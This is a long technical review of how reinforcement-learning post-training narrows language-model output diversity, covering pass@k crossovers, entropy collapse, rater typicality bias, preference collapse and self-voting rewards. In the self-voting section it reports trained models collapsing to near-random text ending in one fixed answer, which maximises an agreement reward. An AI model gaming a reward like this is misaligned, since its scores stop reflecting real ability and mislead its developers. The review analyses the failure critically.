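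The paper's proof doesn't support the claim in its abstract that removing the crossover entirely means giving up the entire gain in pass@1. The proof concerns a rule that no problem's success rate may fall, which is stricter than preventing a crossover. Suppose only strategy 1 can solve an easy problem and a hard one, with success rates of 100 and 20 per cent, and only strategy 2 can solve a third problem, with a success rate of 90 per cent. Moving from a 50/50 to a 60/40 mix raises pass@1 from 0.35 to 0.36. The third problem's success rate falls from 0.45 to 0.36, but the hardest problem's rises from 0.10 to 0.12, which keeps the new mix ahead at every k, so there is no crossover.

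The set-up also builds in the conclusion that reinforcement cannot widen what a model can solve, because it fixes how well each strategy works. Real training can make a model better at carrying out a strategy, and some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable. Liu trained no language model to test the theorem. The main published case comes from *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, in which GRPO leads the base model on one benchmark by 14.9 points at k = 1 but trails it by 0.8 at k = 256. Without a confidence band, a deficit of 0.8 points is weak evidence that the base model overtakes GRPO.

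### Interference between problems

Problems can share a network's parameters as well as strategies. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) calculate how an update on one problem changes the likelihood of a solution to another. They use the same kind of coupling that Huang and colleagues used to group answers to a single problem. If the coupling is negative, rewarding a correct answer to one problem makes a correct answer to the other less likely.

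Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Average accuracy rose steadily, but pass@256 fell below the base model's after about 300 steps. Over the same period, the trained model assigned steadily less probability to correct solutions that the base model had generated for other problems. The researchers call this negative interference. They argue that the model applies reasoning strategies from easily solved problems to others where those strategies work less well.

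The fall in log-probability doesn't by itself show that the model has lost ability, because it can happen while the success rate rises. Suppose the base model writes a correct solution in two wordings, each with probability 0.25. If training changes these probabilities to 0.90 and 0.05, the success rate rises from 50 to 95 per cent, but the average log-probability of the two wordings falls from −1.39 to −1.55. The researchers found stronger evidence by comparing pairs of checkpoints from the same run, where greater interference went with larger falls in pass@128 on the test problems.

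Yang's results on competition problems are separate evidence that training on some problems can make a model worse at others. Given 128 attempts at each problem, DeepScaleR failed on 33 problems that its base model solved and solved 12 that its base model did not. None of these problems was in DeepScaleR's training set, so any real loss must have come from training on other problems.

Problems that are equally hard for a base model can have very different solve rates after training. The base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. On the 33 lost problems, DeepScaleR and ProRL almost always finished with a properly formatted answer, and more than half of the time they gave the same wrong answer to a given problem.

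Some of the losses are due to chance. Of 27 problems that the base model solved exactly once in 128 attempts, DeepScaleR failed to solve 59 per cent and ProRL 44 per cent. Even if a problem's true success rate stayed at 1 in 128, a new set of 128 attempts would all fail about 37 per cent of the time. Other losses are clearly real. Of 22 problems that ProRL lost in an earlier test, 13 remained unsolved after 4,352 attempts.

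Yang attributes the crossovers to this small group, noting that the crossovers disappear when the lost problems are removed. At k = 128 they must disappear, because removing the losses leaves only gains. A better test of what training had done was to give ProRL the start of a correct solution by the base model and let it continue. On nine lost problems, ProRL had become unlikely to complete the right method even after a long correct start. It reached a correct answer in about 2 per cent of attempts when given the first 2,048 tokens, and in 17 per cent when given the first 4,096.

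### When the samples stop differing

Narrowing can also stop a model from learning, because GRPO gets no signal from a group whose answers all succeed or all fail. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) gives the expected variance of the rewards within a group as p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g, where p is the success rate on the problem and g is the number of answers in the group. With eight answers, the expected variance is 0.219 at p = 0.5 and 0.017 at p = 0.02. When p is below 0.083, more than half of these groups contain only failures.

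A model that gives nearly the same answer every time is either almost always right or almost always wrong on a given problem. If its success rates on two problems move from 50 per cent each to 99 and 1 per cent, its average accuracy is unchanged, but the expected variance falls from 0.219 to 0.009 and the model loses most of its training signal.

Aphale and Liu tested how this affects the choice of a starting model. Before RLVR, developers often train a model to imitate worked solutions, and they usually pick the version with the highest pass@1. Aphale and Liu trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 5,000 such solutions for 1 to 5.8 passes, then gave each version 400 steps of GRPO. They repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

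| Passes over the solutions | Entropy before GRPO | Pass@1 before GRPO | Highest pass@10 during GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% |

The version with the best pass@1 before GRPO had the lowest peak during it. All versions started with a pass@64 between 90 and 93 per cent, so they could solve roughly the same problems. The last column comes from only 40 problems with 20 answers each. In a separate evaluation with 128 answers per problem, the least and most heavily trained versions scored 59.7 and 55.3 per cent after GRPO, a much smaller gap.

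Loss of signal explains a weak model's failure to recover better than it explains the initial decline. Even the most heavily trained version started at 18.7 per cent, more than twice the 8.3 per cent threshold. In one run its pass@1 fell from 8.5 per cent at step 50 to 2.0 per cent at step 200, but a missing signal alone would have left the model unchanged. Aphale and Liu suggest that leftover optimiser momentum and weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters, caused further damage.

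The versions of a larger DeepSeek coding model started between 35 and 41 per cent, far above the threshold. They all improved slightly under GRPO and finished close together. This is consistent with the threshold account, though the models also differ in size and family.

### Late collapse in accuracy

In most crossovers, pass@1 keeps rising while performance over many attempts falls. Huang and colleagues describe a more severe failure in which accuracy itself drops abruptly after a long period of improvement. They observed it in Qwen and Phi models trained with GRPO, DAPO and GSPO, including when GRPO had a KL or Jensen-Shannon penalty.

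Their explanation combines two theorems. The first is the concentration theorem described earlier, which applies while accuracy holds up and assumes a very small learning rate, long answers, and training and test problems from the same source. Under the second theorem, a model with accuracy P on N test problems needs at least some constant times m × N^(P − γ) usable strategies, where m is the smallest number of strategies that any problem had at the start and γ limits how often an answer to one problem would be right for another. Because training reduces the number of strategies and accuracy requires many, they argue that accuracy must eventually fall.

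The contradiction is weaker than it sounds because the second theorem doesn't specify its constant. The researchers' cautious estimate of m, the number of strategies per problem, is 4. Going from four strategies to one would reduce the total fourfold, which the constant could offset. A model that kept one reliable method for each problem would still answer everything correctly. Huang and colleagues checked that models with 1.7 to 72 billion parameters satisfy the minimum, but this doesn't show that a model's accuracy collapses as it approaches that minimum.

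Their experiments give more direct support. Distinct strategies had become hard to elicit from collapsed models even with prompting, so these models had lost more than variety in their default answers. However, narrowing is unlikely to explain every crash in reward. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* reports runs in which reward collapsed as entropy rose sharply.

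Huang and colleagues also propose a warning sign, the Mirrored Entanglement Index. For each answer in a group, they calculate a vector showing how the answer's log-probability responds to changes in the logits. The index is the squared length of the vectors' sum divided by the sum of their squared lengths. It equals 1 if the vectors are perpendicular to one another and the group size if they are identical.

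The alarm threshold is 1.013, three standard deviations above normal for models that had not yet had RLVR. For eight vectors of equal length, this corresponds to an average cosine similarity of about 0.002. In a GRPO run, the index passed the threshold early in training, well before accuracy fell. The index therefore detects a departure from the starting state but doesn't indicate when a collapse will come. Its practical value depends on how often it also passes the threshold in runs that don't collapse.

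### Does entropy limit performance?

In 2025, Cui and colleagues proposed a law linking a model's performance R to its entropy H. Liu gives it as R = −a·e^H + b, where a and b are constants fitted to a training run. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.8, lowering entropy from 1.5 to 1 raises performance from 0.35 to 0.53, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0 raises performance only from 0.64 to 0.70. On this reading, training improves performance by lowering entropy, so performance stops improving when no entropy is left.

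Liu's derivation suggests instead that training drives both performance and entropy, and that neither has to cause the other. Suppose many strategies start out equally likely and their success rates are spread evenly just below the best. As training favours the better ones, the gap between average and best performance shrinks roughly as 1 divided by training time. The effective number of surviving strategies, e^H, where H is the entropy over strategies, shrinks at the same rate, so plotting the gap against e^H gives a straight line. If the success rates are packed more densely or more sparsely near the best, the curve has a different exponent. The derivation applies only to the middle of training and to entropy over strategies, which token entropy need not follow.

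The same link holds for a single update, since entropy falls when the update favours common outputs. *CE-GPPO* (2025) derives that entropy changes by approximately minus the covariance between each output's log-probability and the change in its logit. In the earlier A, B, C example, the first small step raises accuracy at a rate of 0.070 and lowers entropy at a rate of 0.029.

Preventing entropy collapse does not always keep performance rising, which suggests that low entropy may not be what limits it. In a run reported by Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, looser clipping prevented entropy collapse in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Entropy remained high and unstable after step 100, but accuracy levelled off. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that entropy fell steadily even when rewards were random, and that it could rise while validation performance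 improved. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) links severe entropy collapse to poor calibration, meaning that a model's confidence is a worse guide to its accuracy, but this link is also a correlation.

These results are evidence against a fixed trade-off between entropy and performance. Low entropy can still do harm by making all the answers in a group succeed or fail together, but high entropy doesn't always prevent this, since eight differently worded answers can all be wrong.

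## Human preferences that favour typical answers

An automatic check gives every correct answer to a problem the same reward, but people comparing two jokes or two essays seldom rate them equally. If they tend to choose the more predictable text, the reward itself is higher for common outputs, whatever the update rule.

### Measuring the bias

When two answers do a task equally well, raters tend to prefer the one to which a base model, trained only to predict text, assigns a higher probability. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this typicality bias. The idea comes from psychology research, which has found that people tend to like what is familiar and to judge easily read text as truer and better.

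Zhang and colleagues tested whether people prefer typical answers using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and measured each answer's typicality as its average log-probability per token under a base model. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model, the usual model of preferences in RLHF, in which the odds that one answer beats another are the exponential of the difference in their rewards. The reward was true quality plus α times the log-probability. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. Each standard deviation of extra typicality multiplied an answer's odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 1.42 to 1.47.

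Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clear, well-organised answer is probably both more helpful and more predictable, so α may partly reflect quality. A second check provides even weaker evidence. On four preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 52 to 62 per cent of pairs, but the check did not hold correctness fixed, and in one dataset GPT-4 made the choices instead of people.

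### From a small bias to a sharper policy

The optimum under a KL penalty multiplies each reference probability by exp(R(y)/β). If R(y) includes α ln ref(y), that part contributes a factor of ref(y)^(α/β), and the optimum becomes proportional to

ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality of y/β)

The last factor is the same for equally good answers, so only the power matters. The table shows its effect on three such answers when α is 0.5.

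| β | Power | Commonest | Middle | Rarest | Effective modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 2.80 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 58% | 27% | 15% | 2.59 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 66% | 24% | 11% | 2.35 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 95% | 4.4% | 0.4% | 1.23 |

If raters are biased towards typical answers, lowering the penalty weight β makes the policy favour the more typical of two equally good answers more strongly, even if the reward model fits the raters perfectly and training reaches the optimum. Without this bias, β has no effect on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities.

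For long answers, however, the measured α gives a power much lower than 6. The regression used the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is 100 times as large for a 100-token answer. An α of 0.57 in the regression therefore becomes 0.0057 in the formula. At β = 0.1, the power is then 1.057, and the shares move only from 50, 30 and 20 per cent to 51, 30 and 19.

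The bias could still reduce diversity through wording. An answer one standard deviation more typical per token gets about 0.35 more reward, which at β = 0.1 multiplies its weight in the optimal policy by about 33. A mode expressed in stock phrases would therefore gain much more weight than an equally common mode whose wording varies more. The HelpSteer data support this kind of narrowing better than a general sharpening towards whatever is most common.

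### When raters disagree

Disagreement between raters is a separate problem from typicality bias, which would operate even if all raters had the same tastes. Suppose 60 per cent prefer answer X to answer Y and 40 per cent prefer Y. A reward model that fits these choices exactly gives X a reward 0.41 higher than Y, the natural logarithm of 60/40. This difference is the same whether everyone leans slightly towards X or two camps hold firm and opposite views. If the reference model produces X and Y equally often, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 produces X 98 per cent of the time.

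With more than two answers, a single reward may not follow the majority. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that fitting one reward to people with different criteria amounts to a Borda count. This method ranks each option by its average share of wins against the others. Suppose 51 people rank three answers X, Y, Z and 49 rank them Y, Z, X. X wins 51 per cent of its comparisons and Y wins 74.5 per cent, so Y gets the highest reward although a majority prefers X.

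In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that a language model can virtually disregard a minority's preference even when the reward model represents people perfectly. They call this extreme case "preference collapse". Their standard is preference matching, which means that on questions with no single right answer, a 51 to 49 split among people should produce a 51 to 49 split in the model's answers. Maximising reward alone fails this test, because the policy with the highest reward always gives the answer that 51 per cent prefer.

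Adding a KL penalty doesn't fix this. At β = 1, the policy's odds are the people's odds multiplied by the reference model's odds. If the reference model gives the majority's answer 90 per cent of the time, the optimal policy gives it 90.4 per cent of the time, and if the reference model gives it 10 per cent of the time, the optimal policy gives it 10.4 per cent of the time. The penalty can therefore suppress either the majority's view or the minority's, depending on which the reference model gives more often. Lowering β reduces the reference model's relative influence but exaggerates small leads in people's preferences, as in the 60 to 40 example.

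Xiao and colleagues derive a regulariser that does match preferences by requiring the matching policy to satisfy the condition for the optimum and solving the resulting differential equation. The only solution, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum, is −ln π(y), whose average is the policy's entropy. The correction therefore replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1, which removes the reference model.

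Applying the entropy bonus directly ruined the text, probably because it spread probability over meaningless strings of tokens, as it did over wrong outputs in the 20-output policy. The perplexity of OPT-1.3B, roughly its effective number of choices per token, reached 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. The working version therefore applies the bonus only to answers that the reference model gives a reasonably high probability, and keeps the KL penalty for the rest. This version reduced the divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B.

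That divergence compares the probabilities of two answers to each prompt. But the same viewpoint can be worded in thousands of ways, and a long answer is far less probable than a short one whatever opinion it expresses. The models did improve on this measure, but that doesn't show that minority views became more common in their output.

Preference matching would also leave typicality bias in place, because it copies whatever the reward model has learned, but it would remove the amplification by β. In the example with α = 0.5, the optimum would raise the reference probabilities to the power 0.5 instead of 6, giving shares of 42, 32 and 26 per cent.

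### Where one family of models lost its variety

If biased preferences were the main cause of lost diversity, most of the loss should occur when preference training begins. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested this on Olmo 3, a family of language models whose developers released a checkpoint after every training stage. They compared 13 models with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, drawing 16 answers per prompt.

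The Think and Instruct lineages go through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers, then DPO on preference pairs, then reinforcement learning (RL) with automatic checks. Think models learn to write out their reasoning, while Instruct models answer directly. The third lineage, RL-Zero, applies RL straight to the base model. The table gives the average change in semantic diversity, measured by the distance between sentence embeddings, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

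| Lineage | SFT | DPO | RL | Retained at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The largest loss of diversity came from imitation, before training used any preferences or rewards. Think-SFT learned from about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by only two teacher models. Instruct-SFT started from Think-SFT, was trained on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, and regained a median of 40 per cent of the lost diversity. DPO then reduced diversity much more in Instruct, which had more of it left, than in Think.

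Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the composition of the data. This is plausible, but the two lineages also differ in their starting points and answer formats, and nobody varied only the number of teachers. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites more direct evidence that data can lead a model to repeat itself. Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's recurring stories about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

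The other three measures in the Olmo study were variety in word sequences, logical contradiction between answers, and the effective number of dissimilar answers, and they did not all fall. On a story-writing task, the effective number of dissimilar answers fell from 6.9 in the base model to about 2.6 in both final models, while Think's score for variety in word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. A judging model preferred the final models' stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. On contested political and moral questions, Think lost 78 per cent of its semantic diversity, yet its answers contradicted one another more often than they agreed. The researchers could not tell whether the contradictions reflected several viewpoints or inconsistency.

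Some of the lost variety was wrong answers. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among all answers and then among only the correct ones.

| Task | Share of the fall that persists among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions | 83% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% |
| Coding (MBPP) | 38% |
| Coding (HumanEval) | less than 10% |

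The absolute amounts are small, with about 1.7 effective modes among the base model's correct answers and 1.3 to 1.6 among the final models' correct answers on most tasks. The researchers removed the reasoning traces before measuring, so the figures for Think describe its final answers and give little information about the methods behind them.

RL-Zero's variety came with lower accuracy. Its versions solved 50 to 61 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared with 93 per cent for Think and 80 per cent for Instruct.

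### Models that vary too much

All these comparisons are with a base model, which may itself be more or less varied than people are. Skobelev and colleagues use human answers as the standard. Their collision ratio is the chance that two answers from the model match, divided by the chance that two answers from people match. A ratio of 2 means that the model has half as many effective choices as people do, and a ratio below 1 means that the model's answers vary more than people's answers do.

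The tests covered two Gemma and two Qwen models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. On three large opinion surveys, three of the four models were too narrow, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth had a ratio close to 1. On programming problems, where programs were compared by structure instead of exact matches, both Gemma models were too narrow and both Qwen models were too varied, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64.

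In the programming result, the human programs had all passed the problem's tests, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python, so some of the Qwen models' extra variety may come from programs that are wrong in different ways. Comparing models with people also differs from measuring diversity loss, because a model can lose good modes during training and still end up more varied than people, or gain some and still be too narrow.

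Fine-tuning on more human answers moved the ratio towards 1, whether it had started above or below. On the surveys, every model stayed within 10 per cent of the human level after training on more than about 3,000 answers. With fewer answers, the ratio could move further from 1. For example, the smaller Qwen model, which had started closest to 1, rose to 2.22 on one survey before falling back.

Random error in fitting is part of the reason a model looks narrow. Suppose people split evenly between two options, and two small training samples produce models with splits of 70 to 30 and 30 to 70. The models are right on average, but two answers from either one match 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for people. A bias in the starting model can have the opposite effect and outweigh this error, making the model too varied. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap in matching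 probability can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model, so a model that fits closely enough must have about the right diversity. This supports imitating a broad sample as a remedy, but the guarantee doesn't extend to training on preferences, where the optimum can differ from the human distribution however much data there is.

### Erased or only unsampled?

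A model that gives one answer every time may still have information about other answers. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and it chose A in all 200 calls. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78 per cent of calls. Raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the distribution, could not have fixed this. On some tasks the top token's logit was about 14 above the next, so a 70 to 30 split would need a temperature near 17, while the interface allows at most 2.

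When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the whole distribution in one reply, it described it almost perfectly. This is unimpressive where the prompt had already stated the probabilities, so their test on 100 opinion-survey questions is stronger evidence. They measured error as the share of probability that would have to move for the model's distribution to match the survey's. The error was 0.46 when they had GPT-4o answer as 100 different personas and pooled the replies. It fell to 0.22, still substantial, when they asked once for the population's distribution.

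Post-training makes the sampling failure worse. Instruction-tuned Llama, Mistral and Qwen models had average errors of 0.34 to 0.54 on a set of simple distributions, compared with about 0.20 for their base models. The Mistral developers describe no RLHF stage, so preferences can't be the only cause here either. In OLMo-2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, the error rose at every stage, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning.

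Verbalized sampling, the remedy in the paper of that name, relies on the same gap. For example, the user asks for five jokes with their probabilities instead of one joke. Even if the model always gives its most likely reply, the most likely list of five contains several different jokes. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a list can reproduce the base model's distribution, but the proof sets the stated probabilities to the base model's. It therefore doesn't show that a model will state matching probabilities in practice.

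In their experiments, asking for probabilities raised semantic diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level of ordinary prompting, with small falls in quality scores. These are the average diversity scores, out of 100:

| Task | One answer per request | Five answers | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

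Between 59 and 89 per cent of the gain came from asking for several answers at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found that asking for probabilities helped little on questions with many valid answers. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 92.8 per cent of them when asked only to list them all, and 87.2 per cent when it also had to state probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4 and 93.8 per cent.

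These results qualify the Olmo study's conclusion that changes at inference alone can't address the collapse. Karouzos and colleagues tested one such change, making the Think models answer without written reasoning, which lowered accuracy and restored almost no diversity. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that its method, which asks for a list, recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity, so at least that much was still in the model. The other third may be gone, or a better prompt might bring it out.

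Asking a model for alternatives works better than forbidding its favourite answer. When GPT-4o was told not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52 per cent of calls. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found the same pattern in character names across 20 models and 44,782 stories. When they banned the overused names, the models began to overuse others. Asking for several sets of names with probabilities cut the chance that two characters shared a name by 89 per cent. But each request starts afresh and can return much the same list as the last, so the researchers also counted how often each name had been used and favoured those with low counts. Together, these steps reduced the chance of a shared name from 7.3 to 0.4 per cent.

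A model can easily produce names, jokes and survey options once it has them in its list, but a method for solving a hard problem is more difficult because the model must also carry it out. Huang and colleagues found that distinct strategies were hard to elicit from the collapsed reasoning models they studied, even with prompting. So although prompting has recovered variety in creative writing, it may not recover a lost solution method.

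## Models that reward or retrain on their own outputs

Developers train some models on problems that have no answer key, using the models' own answers as a guide. They also retrain models on text and images that earlier models generated. In both cases, the training target comes from the system's own outputs rather than from a separate source, such as human raters or automatic checks, so the next version can learn to imitate a common mistake or an accident of sampling.

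### Rewarding the most common answer

When there is no answer key, a vote usually determines the reward. The model answers a problem several times, and a program extracts the final answers. Responses that give the most common answer earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. Training then continues as in RLVR.

A majority vote over a model's attempts can be more or less accurate than a single attempt. If a problem has two possible answers, one right and one wrong, a majority of nine attempts is right 73 per cent of the time when the model is right on 60 per cent of single attempts, but only 27 per cent of the time when it is right on 40 per cent. Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Co-RL* that in this two-answer case the average GRPO update makes the correct answer more likely if its probability is above one half, and less likely if it is below. Training on the model's own votes therefore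 drives that probability to 1 or 0.

Training can raise a model's average accuracy while making it stop solving some problems. Suppose a model is right 60 per cent of the time on half of its problems and 30 per cent of the time on the rest. Trained to the limit, it always solves the easier half and never solves the harder half, so pass@1 rises from 0.45 to 0.50 but pass@8 falls from 0.97 to 0.50.

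The threshold of one half comes from treating all wrong answers as a single answer. In practice, the correct answer only has to be the most common one. If a model gives the correct answer 30 per cent of the time, that answer will usually win a large vote against seven wrong answers at 10 per cent each, but lose if one wrong answer is at 40 per cent.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) calculate how the majority answer's lead grows during training. If each round reached its optimum under a KL penalty of strength β, it would multiply the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). At β = 1, an answer that starts at 40 per cent would rise to 64, 83 and then 93 per cent, whether it was right or wrong. This assumes that each round's policy becomes the reference model for the next. With a fixed reference model, the odds would rise by that factor only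 once and the answer would stop at 64 per cent, but at β = 0.001 even a single increase would bring it close to 100 per cent. They also prove that the policy ends up giving only the initial majority answer, provided that the majority never changes. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar proposition.

GRPO's normalisation also penalises minority answers heavily. If 15 of 16 answers agree, each of them gets an advantage of +0.26 and the other gets −3.87. *JURY-RL* (2026) argues that these penalties grow without limit as consensus strengthens, which suppresses exploration. In a group of 16, however, no penalty can exceed 3.87. An answer key would penalise a lone wrong answer just as heavily, so the majority vote does harm when the lone answer is correct.

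### Gains followed by collapse

Voting worked surprisingly well in early experiments. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on votes among 32 answers per problem. Accuracy on held-out competition problems peaked at about double its level before this training. On two of the three training sets, voting essentially matched the best result from training with an answer key. On the third, DAPO (17,398 problems), accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while accuracy with the answer key kept improving.

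As accuracy fell, the voting reward jumped. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. This earns the maximum reward because identical answers always agree. The random text had high token entropy, so entropy alone would not have revealed the loss of variety in the answers. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (*Don't Peek at the Answer*, 2026) counted the different final answers in each batch. The count dropped rapidly as accuracy collapsed, until whole batches shared one answer.

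He et al. compared voting with four rewards for confidence on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The same rise and fall appeared under nearly every setting, and training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even in the most stable one. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made the model collapse into very short responses, since each extra token lowers that probability, and rewarding low average entropy made it repeat itself.

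Their theorem explains the early gains better than the collapse. If the first majority answer on each problem never changed, the voted labels would stay as accurate as they were at the start, and the model would end up about as accurate as those labels. Instead, the labels became less accurate. One answer spreading from problem to problem would cause this, but the theorem's assumptions exclude that possibility.

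Collapse also depended on the number of training problems. In runs of 600 steps, He and colleagues saw no collapse with 32 or 128 problems, but consistent collapse with 512 or more. They suggest that a small set causes only local memorisation. Another possible explanation is that votes on a few problems soon become unanimous, which leaves no differences in reward to learn from.

An early gain does not prove that a self-generated reward contains information about correctness. In *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026) rewarded models only for brevity or only for low total entropy. With a limit of about 4,000 tokens per answer, training Qwen3-8B for brevity raised its score on a competition set from 1.25 to 42.9 per cent, as the share of answers cut off at the limit fell from 98 to 47 per cent. These models also eventually collapsed,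 though those that had started out better at mathematics generally did so later.

### Why wrong votes can still teach

The two-answer calculation leaves out the parameters that different problems share. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that this sharing makes most wrong votes harmless. At practical batch sizes, a problem's own gradient accounts for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's answer to it, and the rest comes from the other problems in the batch. Wrong votes therefore matter only if they push the parameters in the same direction.

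To test this, they compared the update from votes with the update from an answer key on five models. After a correction for sampling noise, the cosine similarity was 1 within the margin of error, meaning that the two updates pointed in the same direction. Flipping 30 per cent of the true labels at random also left the direction unchanged. The similarity fell to −0.13 when they flipped the same share by a rule that counted the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as right.

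Training on majority votes even corrected some wrong majority answers. Of 66 hard held-out problems on which Qwen3-4B's majority answer was wrong, 13 had a correct majority answer after 20 training steps, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Training on the answer key led to a larger improvement. On a standard mathematics test, it raised the accuracy of 64-answer majority votes from 74.7 to 84.5 per cent, while training on votes raised it to 77.2 per cent.

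This is good evidence about single updates, and it explains why training on votes works so well at first. It is weaker evidence about the late collapse. An answer that spreads to every problem is a shared error, which does not cancel, and 20 steps are too few to show whether one would emerge. Over the nine steps that Wilson and colleagues tracked, errors already accumulated slightly faster than they would in a random walk. They also expect trouble when training repeatedly returns to the same problems, but He and colleagues found that training repeatedly on 32 problems whose votes were almost all wrong still improved accuracy on other problems.

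### Borrowing a vote or masking the answer

Yang and colleagues weaken the loop by having two models learn from each other's votes. When there are two possible answers, both models converge on the right one if their starting probabilities of giving it add up to more than 1. A model that starts at 0.9 can therefore bring one that starts at 0.2 to the right answer. But models that start at 0.6 and 0.3 both end up wrong, even though the first would have reached the right answer by learning from its own votes.

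Pairing models from different families helped most, because they make different mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 58.3 per cent on seven benchmarks when it was trained alongside a Llama model and one of the two received reworded problems. It averaged 54.9 per cent when trained on its own votes and 57.9 per cent when trained with an answer key. In a longer comparison, Yang and colleagues found that training a model on its own votes collapsed late and ended about 22 points behind paired training on a mathematics test.

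Ye and colleagues keep a single model but change what it learns from the vote. They argue that a model can increase agreement among its answers by making certain answer tokens more probable, without reasoning any better. Their method, OM-GRPO, therefore leaves the tokens of the final answer out of the update. It also replaces the all-or-nothing reward with one equal to the share of the group that gave the same answer, and it adds votes by showing the model pairs of its own solutions and asking for a short answer. The table gives average scores over nine benchmarks.

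| Model | Majority vote | OM-GRPO | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 32.6 | 35.2 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.9 | 31.2 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4 | 43.3 | 43.9 |

Ye and colleagues saw no collapse with OM-GRPO. Where a rival method collapsed, they used its best checkpoint, so the table understates the difference in stability. The averages don't isolate the effect of the mask, because the reward changed too. The mask also doesn't remove the incentive to agree, because the conclusion often appears in the reasoning before the final answer, where the update still applies, and the new reward is still highest for the most common answer.

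### Losing diversity without a reward

A loop can lose diversity even if nothing in it favours one output over another. Suppose a model generates n samples, and the next model reproduces exactly the frequencies in those samples. Two outputs drawn from the new model have a 1/n chance of tracing back to the same training sample, in which case they are identical. Otherwise they trace back to two independent draws from the old model, so they differ as often as two outputs of the old model would. The chance that two outputs differ is therefore multiplied, on average, by 1 − 1/n each round. With n = 100, about 37 per cent of the original chance is left after 100 rounds.

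Biologists call the same process genetic drift. Unlike the reinforcement described by the ratio law, it does not favour the leader, because each mode's share stays the same on average. If methods A and B start with shares of 62.5 and 37.5 per cent, B has a 37.5 per cent chance of eventually becoming the only method.

Rare modes disappear first. A mode with a 1 per cent share has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from 100 samples, and once absent it cannot return. Drift among common modes is slow when samples are plentiful. With a million samples per round, halving the chance that two outputs differ would take about 690,000 rounds.

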